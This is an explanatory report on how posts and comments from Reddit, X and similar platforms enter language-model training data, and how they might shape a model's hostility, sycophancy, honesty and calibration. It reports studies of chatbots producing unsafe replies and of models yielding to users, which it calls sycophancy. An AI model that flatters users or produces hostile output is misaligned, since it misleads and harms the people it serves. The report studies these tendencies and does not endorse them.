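# How training on social platform conversation shapes the character of language models

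## What social platform text is and how it enters a language model

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models. The models learn from very large collections of writing, part of which comes from microblogs such as X, where people publish short public posts, and forums such as Reddit, where people start threads and reply to one another. Social platform text means the posts, comments and replies that users write on these sites. It excludes the articles and other web pages that users link to, although those links have also been used to build training data.

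Developers value this writing because, unlike most books and encyclopedias, it records people talking to one another on almost every subject. The worry is that a model picks up habits along with the language, which could affect four traits. Hostility is insulting, threatening or demeaning output, including agreement with such statements by others. Sycophancy is changing an answer or judgement to suit the user without new evidence. Honesty requires a model not to assert what it has reason to think is false, including about itself. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or assigns matches how often it is right.

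These are traits of character, meaning stable tendencies in how a model speaks and acts across many prompts (the texts that users or developers give it to respond to). The tendencies must hold across many prompts because a language model continues whatever text it receives. Almost any model, trained on almost any data, is likely to produce more abuse when given the first half of an abusive thread. That response shows little beyond the model's ability to recognise an abusive thread.

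*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), Facebook's paper on its BlenderBot chatbot, reports a test of a small model trained on Reddit comments. The researchers ran the model's replies through a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that flags unsafe language. When the model replied to Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies, close to the 18.5% it flagged among people's replies in the same setting. When the model replied to small talk between paid crowdworkers, the classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies, about three times the 3.8% it flagged among people's. The evidence is thin, since the classifier makes mistakes and a plain list of banned words caught almost nothing in the small talk from either the model or the people. Still, the small talk result is the kind of evidence needed for a claim about the model's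 character, because the prompts did not invite unsafe language.

### Training stages and mixture weights

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Reddit portion of a large open collection of training text contains 72 billion words. The tokenizer used for the count turned them into 89 billion tokens.

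Most of what a model learns comes from next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training reduces the quantity

L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

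where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the parameters. The sum has no term for truth or courtesy. Accurate prediction of a sneering reply lowers it just as accurate prediction of a helpful one does, and a falsehood that thousands of people repeat is simply text that becomes easier to predict.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. It often ends with a separate stage, mid-training, on a smaller, selected mixture that may include question-and-answer data. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so through instruction tuning (imitation of example answers), preference tuning (training towards answers that people or other models rate more highly) and reinforcement learning (reward for outputs that score well).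 Researchers also use continual pretraining, which is further next-token training of an already trained model on new text. It takes much less computation than training from scratch, so it suits experiments on how a particular kind of text affects a model.

How much a source can influence a model depends partly on its mixture weight, the share of all training tokens that comes from that source, counting repeats. Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens, and a forum supplies 20 billion tokens that are read three times during training. The forum then accounts for 60 billion of the trillion tokens, a weight of 6%. Someone who looked only at the size of the forum's files would estimate 2%. Developers repeat sources on purpose, and the software that Soldaini and colleagues released with Dolma does this by reading the same files again. The sizes of the sources in a published corpus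 therefore give only a first approximation of the mixture weights used to train a model on it.

### Five routes from a platform to a model

Platforms reach language models by five routes, which differ in how much of the users' own wording the model ever trains on.

The most direct route is to use raw conversation as training text. A thread branches when a comment gets several replies, but a model needs a single sequence of text, so the developer has to decide what to keep. Roller and colleagues made every comment a separate example and trained the model to produce it from the chain of comments above it. Their filters removed comments by known bots, comments containing a web address, comments of more than 128 tokens and anything deeper than the seventh level of a thread. None of the filters concerned tone, although one that removed comments marked as removed or deleted would have caught some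 of what moderators had taken down. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut their Reddit data by about 66%. Both methods train the model to write the next comment, so a platform's manner can pass into the model's own output most clearly by this route.

Developers can also use a platform to select text from elsewhere on the web. In 2019, OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping a page only if the post with the link had earned at least three points in votes. Reddit users' taste therefore shaped the corpus, but it contained the linked pages and not the users' conversations. People who describe GPT-2 as "trained on Reddit" often blur this distinction. A single model can be trained on both kinds of text. The corpus for OPT, a family of models from Meta, included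 Reddit comments as well as OpenWebText2, a later collection of pages gathered through Reddit links.

Votes can also serve as training data. Preference tuning needs pairs of answers with the better one labeled, and forum votes provide something similar. Stanford Human Preferences, a 2023 dataset, pairs two comments under the same Reddit post and counts one as preferred if it was posted later but has the higher score, so its higher score can't be explained by having had more time to collect votes. A model trained on these pairs learns what a crowd approved of. This matters for sycophancy because a crowd may approve of agreement as readily as of a good answer.

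Forum answers can also set the standard of "quality" for a filter that selects web pages. In 2024 the DCLM project (DataComp for Language Models), a collaboration between universities and companies, trained a small classifier to pick out good pages. Its examples of good text were high-scoring answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations, and a set of instructions and answers. The project used the classifier to score ordinary web pages and kept roughly the top tenth. The resulting corpus may contain few forum comments and still lean towards pages that resemble a popular forum explanation. Every such filter reflects someone's preference. An older tool, which Soldaini and colleagues also ran on their web pages, ranks pages by their similarity to Wikipedia. They describe the criteria behind quality filters, including their own, as "inherently ideological".

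Finally, a chatbot can search a platform while it composes an answer and place what it finds in the prompt. This is not training, because the model doesn't change, but the posts can still alter what the user sees. Google's AI summaries in search results draw on Reddit in this way. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." Anyone attributing a chatbot's tone to its training has to rule out this route first. Grok, for example, can read X posts while it answers, so a public failure may have come from its prompt rather than its training.

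### What developers disclosed up to 2024

The best-documented figures on raw conversation are several years old. The extreme case is BlenderBot, a 2020 chatbot whose generative models were pretrained entirely on Reddit. Roller and colleagues used 1.5 billion comments from up to July 2019, with 56.8 billion tokens of comments to predict and 88.8 billion tokens of preceding thread as context. They then tuned the models on four much smaller sets of conversations by crowdworkers, because they wanted more personality, knowledge and empathy than Reddit alone had supplied, and fewer unsafe replies. When asked whom they would rather talk to at length, human judges chose the best model over Meena, a rival chatbot from Google, in 75% of comparisons.

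In 2022, Google described PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters. Google's paper lists "social media conversations", in many languages, as 50% of the 780-billion-token training mixture, or about 390 billion tokens. Web pages came second at 27%. The label does not identify the platforms the conversations came from.

The documentation for OPT, from the same year, has roughly the opposite gap. Zhang and colleagues name the source of their conversations, a public archive of Reddit, and explain how they cut the threads down, but they do not give Reddit's share of the corpus of about 180 billion tokens. They mention a "significant presence of unmoderated social media discussions" and suggest that it may have helped the largest OPT model recognise hate speech. Training covered 300 billion tokens, so some of the text must have been repeated, and even a figure for Reddit's share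 of the files would not have established its mixture weight.

Dolma (2024) lists the size of each of its sources. Reddit supplied 89 billion of its 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%, but 377 million of its 4,367 million documents, or 8.6%. The shares differ because a Reddit document averaged fewer than 240 tokens and a web page more than 660, so the choice of unit can triple a forum's apparent importance. The Reddit figures may not include all the forum writing in Dolma, since a general web crawl can pick up discussion pages from other sites. Soldaini and colleagues also trained small models to compare ways of preparing the Reddit text, which bears on the effects of changing its form.

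These figures fall from all of the mixture to half to 3%, but they are not evidence of a steady decline because they come from projects with different purposes. BlenderBot specialized in small talk, PaLM was a general model, and Dolma was a corpus for researchers to use as they liked. Meanwhile, the companies with the most widely used models had stopped publishing comparable figures. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, in some cases not even its size.

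### What company documents show in 2025 and 2026

The evidence about current commercial models consists mostly of licences, privacy settings and legal filings. These can show that a company has platform text and the right to train on it, but usually not how much of that text went into a given model.

Reddit sells access to its users' comments. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that Google bought a licence in February 2024 for $60 million a year. OpenAI followed in May 2024, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement lets OpenAI both display Reddit content and train on it, so one contract covers two of the five routes. Quartz (2026) still described the training right as current in July 2026.

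The trade in data licences is small relative to the attention it receives. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* puts Reddit's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $805 million, including $762 million from advertising. That leaves $43 million, about 5%, for everything else, licences included. Investors had hoped for more licensing, and Reddit's shares fell by 21% after the company announced no new data licences with those results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

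A model may have been trained on a platform's text even if its developer has no licence for it. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of user comments to train Claude. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, cites the case as an example of what public disclosures leave out. Anthropic's public summary contained nothing about scraped sites that would help an outsider judge the allegation.

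Companies that own a platform need no licence from anyone else. In July 2024 X switched on a setting, by default for all users, that let it use their posts and their exchanges with Grok for "training and fine-tuning purposes". MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) explained how to switch it off, which was then possible only on the website, not in the app. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from Grok's developer, xAI, dated 8 July, lists "social media posts" among the kinds of text in pretraining, but names X only in an assurance that the company does not train on posts by users who have opted out.

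Five weeks later the company, by then renamed SpacexAI, issued a revision to cover Grok 4.6, a further-tuned version of the same model. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 12 August, lists "X social media posts" in the pretraining text alongside scientific papers, legal documents and source code. This is primary-source evidence that a current frontier model was pretrained on X posts. The summary doesn't give their share of the text, but it puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens, so even 1% would be over 100 billion tokens, more than the entire Reddit portion of Dolma.

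Meta states that it trains its AI models on publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook, along with people's interactions with its AI features. The public posts and comments on these sites closely resemble text from microblogs and forums, although neither site is strictly a microblog or a forum. Meta says that public content from its products helps the models understand context and keeps their behaviour "aligned with people's expectations", so it expects the posts to influence behaviour as well as knowledge. It publishes no measurement of that influence, and about the quantity of data it says only that models generally train on trillions of tokens.

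New laws have made such documents more common but not much more exact. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, whose stated aim is a "common minimal baseline". For text, a developer ticks one of three size bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens, and answers yes or no for each type of source. Nobody outside the company checks the answers. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a company that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

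The form also requires developers to list the top 10% of the domain names from which they collected web text, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A complete list could show whether a forum was among a developer's main sources. By 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, AIAL had assessed 39 summaries and found that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. SpacexAI's revised summary, ten days later, mentioned X in the relevant box as an example of a content-sharing service and described its other sources by category.

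AIAL has continued to collect and grade the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* covers the 80 summaries it could find, and also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none. Small developers explicitly committed to openness, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, received the top grades. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scores above C+ for transparency. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose summary dates from September 2026, received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

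California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, compared the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both describe general categories of data without identifying a specific dataset. xAI had already sued to block the law. In its complaint, reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". The case has since reached an appeals court. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, said in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected an opinion before the end of 2026.

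## Who writes on microblogs and forums, and how they write

Companies don't disclose enough to show how much social platform text their models are trained on, but most of that text is public and researchers have studied it for years. It is a poor sample of how people talk because most users post little or nothing, ranking systems and votes favour some posts over others, and moderators delete some posts. Users also notice which posts do well and which disappear, and this affects what they write next.

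### Who posts

A platform's users differ from the wider population. In a survey of 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center found that 25% used Reddit and 18% used X. Among adults under 30, 40% used Reddit and 31% used X, compared with 6% and 7% of those aged 65 and over. Reddit use was also higher among college graduates (36%) than among people with no education beyond high school (12%). X had a wider gap between the sexes than Reddit, with 23% of men and 14% of women using it.

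Few people on these platforms write much. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* tracked 917 public accounts over three months in 2021. The most active quarter of users produced 97% of all tweets. They posted a median of 65 times a month, while the median for everyone else was zero. Even the active users seldom started a conversation. Original tweets made up 14% of their posts, replies 33% and retweets 49%. If a developer discarded the retweets as duplicates, about two thirds of these users' remaining posts would be replies.

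Among Twitter users who had averaged at least 20 tweets a month, 77% told Pew that they used the site to express their opinions, compared with 29% of those who posted less. The frequent posters were about twice as likely to have experienced harassment there, yet less likely to call the tone of discussion a major problem.

Reddit is similarly top-heavy. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, analysed the comments posted in 2021 month by month. A typical month had about 10 million commenters in 200,000 subreddits, the topical forums that make up the site. A fifth of the commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one. Activity also becomes more concentrated as a subreddit grows. The number of comments in a month, C, rises faster than the number of commenters, U, roughly as

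C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27.

By this formula, a subreddit with 100 commenters gets about 210 comments a month, or about two each. One with 100,000 commenters gets about 840,000, or more than eight each, and a small core of users writes much of the additional volume. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned real users to subreddits, so it can't be explained just by large groups being more likely to include a few very active people.

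Pretraining counts every token equally, so a person who writes 500 comments a month has about 500 times the weight of someone who writes one comment of the same length. The same imbalance exists beyond X and Reddit. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, found that most commenters posted only once or twice. Such counts leave out people who only read, who make up 90% of users according to a common rule of thumb.

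The people who post most about politics tend to be the most partisan. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two nationally representative surveys in which US citizens reported how often they visited and posted on Facebook and Twitter. The larger the gap between how warmly respondents felt towards each party, the more often they posted about politics. Between 2020 and 2024, the partisan balance of posting on Twitter (by then X) swung by about 50 percentage points, from a Democratic lead of roughly 45 points to a modest Republican lead. The balance of users moved much less and still leaned slightly Democratic. These figures are self-reported, but a swing this large means that two archives of the same site, collected four years apart, could have opposite political leanings.

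Abuse also comes from a small share of accounts, although those accounts write a lot that is harmless too. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and ran most of them through a classifier that scores text for severe toxicity from 0 to 1. They left out forums marked as adult, where sexual language is usually welcome. The 3.1% of accounts that had posted at least one comment scoring above 0.9 wrote 33.3% of all comments. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of the total, and nearly two thirds of them were insults. A developer who excluded every abusive account would therefore lose a third of all comments to remove the less than 1% that are toxic.

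The 3.1% depends heavily on the cutoff. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, found that a cutoff of 0.5 raised the share of accounts to 33.1% in the same data. Much of that increase probably comes from comments wrongly flagged as toxic. When Kumar and colleagues applied the same cutoff to accounts that had never exceeded 0.9 and checked a sample of the flagged comments by hand, they judged only 19% to be toxic. The Americans in Lee and colleagues' surveys guessed, on average, that 41% of Reddit accounts had posted something severely toxic, which is too high by any of the cutoffs. However, their guess about how much of Reddit's content such accounts produce was close to correct.

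### What ranking and votes reward

A platform's full archive includes posts that nobody read as well as those that millions read. The platform's ranking of posts can still shape the archive, because users learn what attracts attention. Ranking has a stronger influence when developers train only on popular posts.

The most careful evidence about what ranking favours comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study of X when it was still called Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order. Earlier studies had found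 that emotional tweets got more engagement, but this could have reflected users' choices of whom to follow. Comparing the two sets controls for those choices.

The tweets that the ranking system selected expressed more anger than the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24 in both cases. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. People evidently engage with political posts that they say they would rather not see, so engagement is an unreliable measure of what they value.

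The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covers about two weeks on a site that has since changed. But later work has produced similar results. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. An AI agent with a fixed persona operated each account, choosing which posts to like and whom to follow. Across more than 200,000 views of posts, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and political material than the chronological one. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2023 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues that found a tilt towards emotional and toxic posts.

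X's ranking also has a political lean. Morosini and colleagues found that it amplified right-leaning posts but gave left-leaning ones no significant boost. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news media. The lean predates Elon Musk's purchase of the site. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Twitter's own earlier study found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

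Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on how warmly users felt towards the two parties. But they found that exposure to the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Ranking therefore also changes the chronological feed over time. Because researchers use that feed as a baseline, comparing the two feeds may understate ranking's total influence.

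None of this shows that people change how they write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested that directly in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They built a classifier for moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, half of whom had tweeted about a contested Supreme Court nomination and half about an airline's mistreatment of a passenger. They then checked whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted outrage on the next, adjusting for the user's followers, tweeting frequency and feedback on other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage rose by 2% to 3% the next day.

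The effect is small, and tweet histories cannot establish that likes caused it, but two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter also supported the explanation that users learn from feedback. Feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. The researchers suggest that these users had already made their larger adjustments. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, users expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes made less difference to them. A post that receives no likes can therefore still have a style that its author learned from posts that were liked.

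*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* recounts an earlier study of Twitter debates by Brady and others, in which each word that combined moral judgement with emotion raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. This is the best-known figure on wording, but Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate work of this kind have had mixed results, so it should not be treated as a constant. Their own experiment is firmer evidence that ranking favours angry posts.

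On Reddit, users vote comments up or down, and the net score, called karma, depends partly on whether the writer sounds like a regular. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, studied long threads from 2014 and early 2015 in eight subreddits. To separate style from topic, they kept only 854 words (very common ones and a few that each community favoured) and replaced every other word with its part of speech. They then built a simple statistical language model of each subreddit and checked which one best predicted each unseen thread. This method picked the right community 86.5% of the time, compared with 71% for a method based on topics and 11% for guessing.

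In all eight subreddits, threads whose style was closer to the local norm also had higher karma. The rank correlation ranged from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics. Threads closer to the norm in topic had no such advantage and often had lower karma. These correlations don't show that style earned the votes. But votes may partly reward matching the local style, so developers who use them as preference data have reason to be cautious about treating high-scoring comments as good answers.

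### What moderators remove

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit, with much help from bots. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits. Bots carried out 73% of roughly 25,800 actions a day. Bots and people together removed about 6,000 comments and 3,500 posts a day. That is roughly 7% of comments and 40% of posts, based on the paper's rounded figures for average traffic, although moderators also approve some posts that a bot has removed. The subreddits had agreed to share their logs and many covered niche subjects, so the rates may not hold for the whole site. If they are close to typical, moderation affects the posts that start threads far more than the replies.

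A forum where moderators remove few comments is not necessarily civil. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) compares discussions of links to reliable and unreliable news sites. In r/bicycling, moderators removed 2% of the comments on reliable news and 19% of those on unreliable news. In r/bitchute, named after a video site known for toxic and conspiratorial material, moderators removed 0.5%.

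Official rules explain only part of what moderators do. In *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), Kim, Beniwal and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 97 subreddits, using comments that moderators removed in 2016 and 2017 and an equal number of other comments. They then scored phrases by how strongly each one predicted removal, with 0.5 as neutral. The phrase "holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. In r/politics, "do you speak english" scored 0.94, because users said it to accuse one another of being Russian spies.

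Some standards apply almost everywhere. A classifier that did not know which subreddit a comment came from predicted removals with an F1 score of 0.73, where a score of 1 would mean it missed no removals and flagged no comments by mistake. Classifiers trained separately for each subreddit scored 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when the researchers told it the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when they added the official rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognised common violations, such as hate speech and spam, and that the more specific standards cannot be inferred from the rules as written.

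Whether a model is trained on removed comments depends on when someone copied the site. Kim and colleagues could study these comments only because earlier researchers had recorded comments as they appeared, then checked a day later which ones were gone. Such an archive keeps the text that moderators deleted, while a copy made later has only the placeholder "[removed]". Two Reddit corpora from the same month can therefore differ considerably in tone, even if their documentation describes them identically.

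### Habits of style

Brevity is the easiest habit to measure. Kumar and colleagues kept only English comments of 15 to 300 characters, which made up about four fifths of their 2.2 billion Reddit comments. Most Reddit comments are therefore no longer than two or three sentences. X limits posts to 280 characters for users who don't pay. Such short posts leave little room for evidence or qualifications, which probably encourages people to give a verdict without reasons. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, the rules require commenters to give their verdict as a standard abbreviation, such as NTA for "not the asshole".

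Much of the writing consists of replies. People need a reason to reply, such as correcting someone, and often just press the like button when they agree. However, they are more likely to express agreement when replying to offensive comments than to inoffensive ones, which is relevant to hostility on these platforms.

In-jokes and jargon set communities apart. Tran and Ostendorf identified characteristic words such as "reps" and "rack" in r/fitness, "basically" in r/askscience and "totally" in r/askwomen. An outsider can easily learn some local usage from context, but might miss the shared suspicion that made "do you speak english" hostile in r/politics.

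Sarcasm is a harder case because the words mean the opposite of what they appear to mean. Some Reddit users mark it with "/s", but many do not. Next-token prediction treats sincere praise of a bad idea and a parody of it the same way unless the surrounding text shows that the parody is a joke. Sarcasm may also distort the statistics on abuse. A manual check found that 28% of the comments Kumar and colleagues' method had flagged as toxic were not, and sarcasm and friendly insults plausibly explain some of these errors.

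Users often offer personal anecdotes as proof. Tran and Ostendorf's list of typical words includes "wife" and "single" for r/askmen and "mom" and "husband" for r/askwomen, as one would expect where people answer questions from their own lives. Anecdotes are reasonable evidence of how couples share housework but much less suitable for answering a question about drug interactions, and a model trained on both kinds of thread has to learn the difference from context.

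### One claim in four places

The popular belief that medieval Europeans drank beer because their water was unsafe can illustrate the differences between venues.

On X, the belief would probably spread best as one confident sentence at the start of a thread. Each post in the thread has to make sense on its own, because a repost can separate it from the others. The replies would include jokes, corrections and attacks on the author. According to Milli and colleagues, replying was one of ten kinds of engagement that Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted in April 2023, so all of these replies could help the thread.

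In r/AskHistorians, the belief would appear as a question. The subreddit's rules call for in-depth answers from people who know the scholarship and can provide sources on request, and moderators delete jokes, guesses and family stories. The answers that remain are usually several paragraphs long and may explain where evidence is lacking. Their calm tone doesn't reflect everything people try to post there. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Gilbert that documented abuse of the forum's users and moderators, from name-calling to death threats.

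In r/ChangeMyView, posters must hold the view they post and be open to persuasion. Direct replies must challenge some part of the view, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes it. The format produces long arguments, concessions and explicit changes of mind with reasons, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy. Participants can still be hard on one another. In Tran and Ostendorf's data, 16.7% of r/ChangeMyView comments ended with a score of zero or below, compared with 9.1% in r/askscience and 23.6% in r/worldnews.

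4chan is a set of image boards with no voting, where most people post without a name or an account. On a typical board, a reply moves the thread back to the top, and threads that stop getting replies soon disappear, so provocation is a good way to keep people discussing a subject. The beer question would attract blunt, profane replies full of in-jokes. Those replies would reach a training corpus only if somebody had archived the board.

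Anonymity alone probably does not explain the tone of 4chan. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years. In these waves of public anger, people who gave their names were more aggressive than people who did not. Petitions are a special setting, since signers may be proud of their indignation, but 4chan's light moderation and its users' taste for insults are at least as likely to explain its tone as anonymity is.

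Judging by each venue's rules and what it rewards, hedging is probably most common in r/AskHistorians, fairly common in r/ChangeMyView, and scarce in viral posts and on 4chan. A count of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" would be better evidence. The difference matters for calibration because models learn to express doubt partly from text like this.

### What the platforms have in common

The term "social media" is more useful for describing the circumstances in which people write than for naming a style. People write briefly, in public, often to strangers, and see at once how others react. Their styles vary too much for one name to be of much use. Tran and Ostendorf could tell subreddits apart by style within a single website, and the gap between r/AskHistorians and 4chan is probably wider than most of the gaps they measured.

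Several biases recur across platforms. A small share of users writes most of the text on Twitter, on Reddit and under news articles. The most polarised people post the most about politics on both Facebook and Twitter. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites research by Rathje and others which found that hostility towards the other side attracts engagement on more than one platform. Each of these biases gives the text more conflict and certainty than researchers would find if they surveyed the same users.

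The platforms do not share a political leaning. In Pew's 2026 survey, 32% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic used Reddit, compared with 20% on the Republican side, while X drew about equally from both. People who post on X had already moved towards the Republicans by 2024. Moderation differs even more, both between sites and within them. Google's description of half of PaLM's training mixture as "social media conversations" therefore gives very little information about the tone or politics of that text.

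## How the writing of many people can become the character of one model

A training corpus contains the writing of millions of people who differ in temper, knowledge and honesty, yet a finished chatbot has a fairly consistent manner. One explanation, which several researchers have proposed in some form, is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, called personas, such as a patient teacher or an internet troll, and that post-training selects one of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, named this idea and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*.

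By this argument, a model trained on social platform text learns to predict what comes next, and to do this well it infers what kind of speaker is writing. Post-training then selects one speaker and reshapes it into an assistant. The speakers available in the pretraining text may therefore affect what the assistant is like.

### The steps of the argument and their weak points

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what text comes next, but a model that can predict what people write won't necessarily behave like them. It can assign a high probability to an insult in an abusive thread and still be very unlikely to insult someone who asks about tax. Its predictions can also be wrong. Marks and colleagues mention models that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and they attribute such errors to the models' limited abilities, not to the kind of speaker being imitated.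 Some bad replies from a model trained on forum threads could likewise be failed predictions rather than accurate imitations of what people wrote.

Knowing who is writing makes the next words easier to predict. Marks and colleagues show the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story about Linda, who asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A sensible continuation has to fit what each of them wants. In the same way, a model predicts the next comment in a thread better if it infers whether the commenter is an expert or a heckler.

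But a model may not reliably infer who is speaking. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports tests of checkpoints (copies saved during training) of two open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The models switched back and forth between treating a set of facts as disconnected and treating them as signs of one coherent persona. More training did not always help. An OLMo 3 checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than one saved after 4.9 trillion.

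Some habits of finished assistants seem inherited from human speakers. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which its developers had no obvious reason to teach it. Yet post-training may do more than select a persona for the assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training therefore changed how the model wrote the user's words, which is hard to explain if it only selected a persona for the assistant. Marks and colleagues are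 unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that much more post-training could teach more behaviour from scratch.

The conclusion about the supply of speakers is the least certain part of this argument. A model may need only a modest number of examples to learn a persona, in which case adding more would change little. Post-training may also outweigh the mix of speakers a model learned earlier. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that most models already yielded to users before post-training, but post-training largely determined which questions they yielded on. Exposure to bad behaviour could even help, because a model that can recognise hostility may be easier to train away from it.

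### A mixture of speakers

A simple formula expresses the idea that a model first infers a speaker and then writes as that speaker would:

p(reply | prompt) = Σ p(type | prompt) × p(reply | prompt, type), summed over speaker types.

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that a particular type of speaker is writing, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this type of speaker would give this reply. The mixture weight of a source affects the first factor because it determines how common each type of speaker is before the model processes the prompt.

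An invented example shows how much the share of platform text could matter. Suppose there are only two types of writer, platform users and everyone else, and that 10% of platform replies are hostile, compared with 1% of other text. If platform text makes up 5% of training, the hostile share of all training text is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. If the developer raises platform text to 50% of training, the hostile share rises to 5.5%, nearly four times as much.

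Suppose the prompt looks like a forum thread and is 20 times as likely to occur in platform text as elsewhere. At a weight of 5%, the odds that a platform user is writing start at 1 to 19, and the prompt raises them to 20 to 19, or about 51%. Expected hostility is then 5.6%. At a weight of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. Expected hostility is then 9.6%, so the same tenfold increase in weight less than doubles the rate. The increase also has little effect if the prompt is 20 times as likely to occur outside the platform, as a formal request might be, because hostility then rises only from 1.0% to 1.4%.

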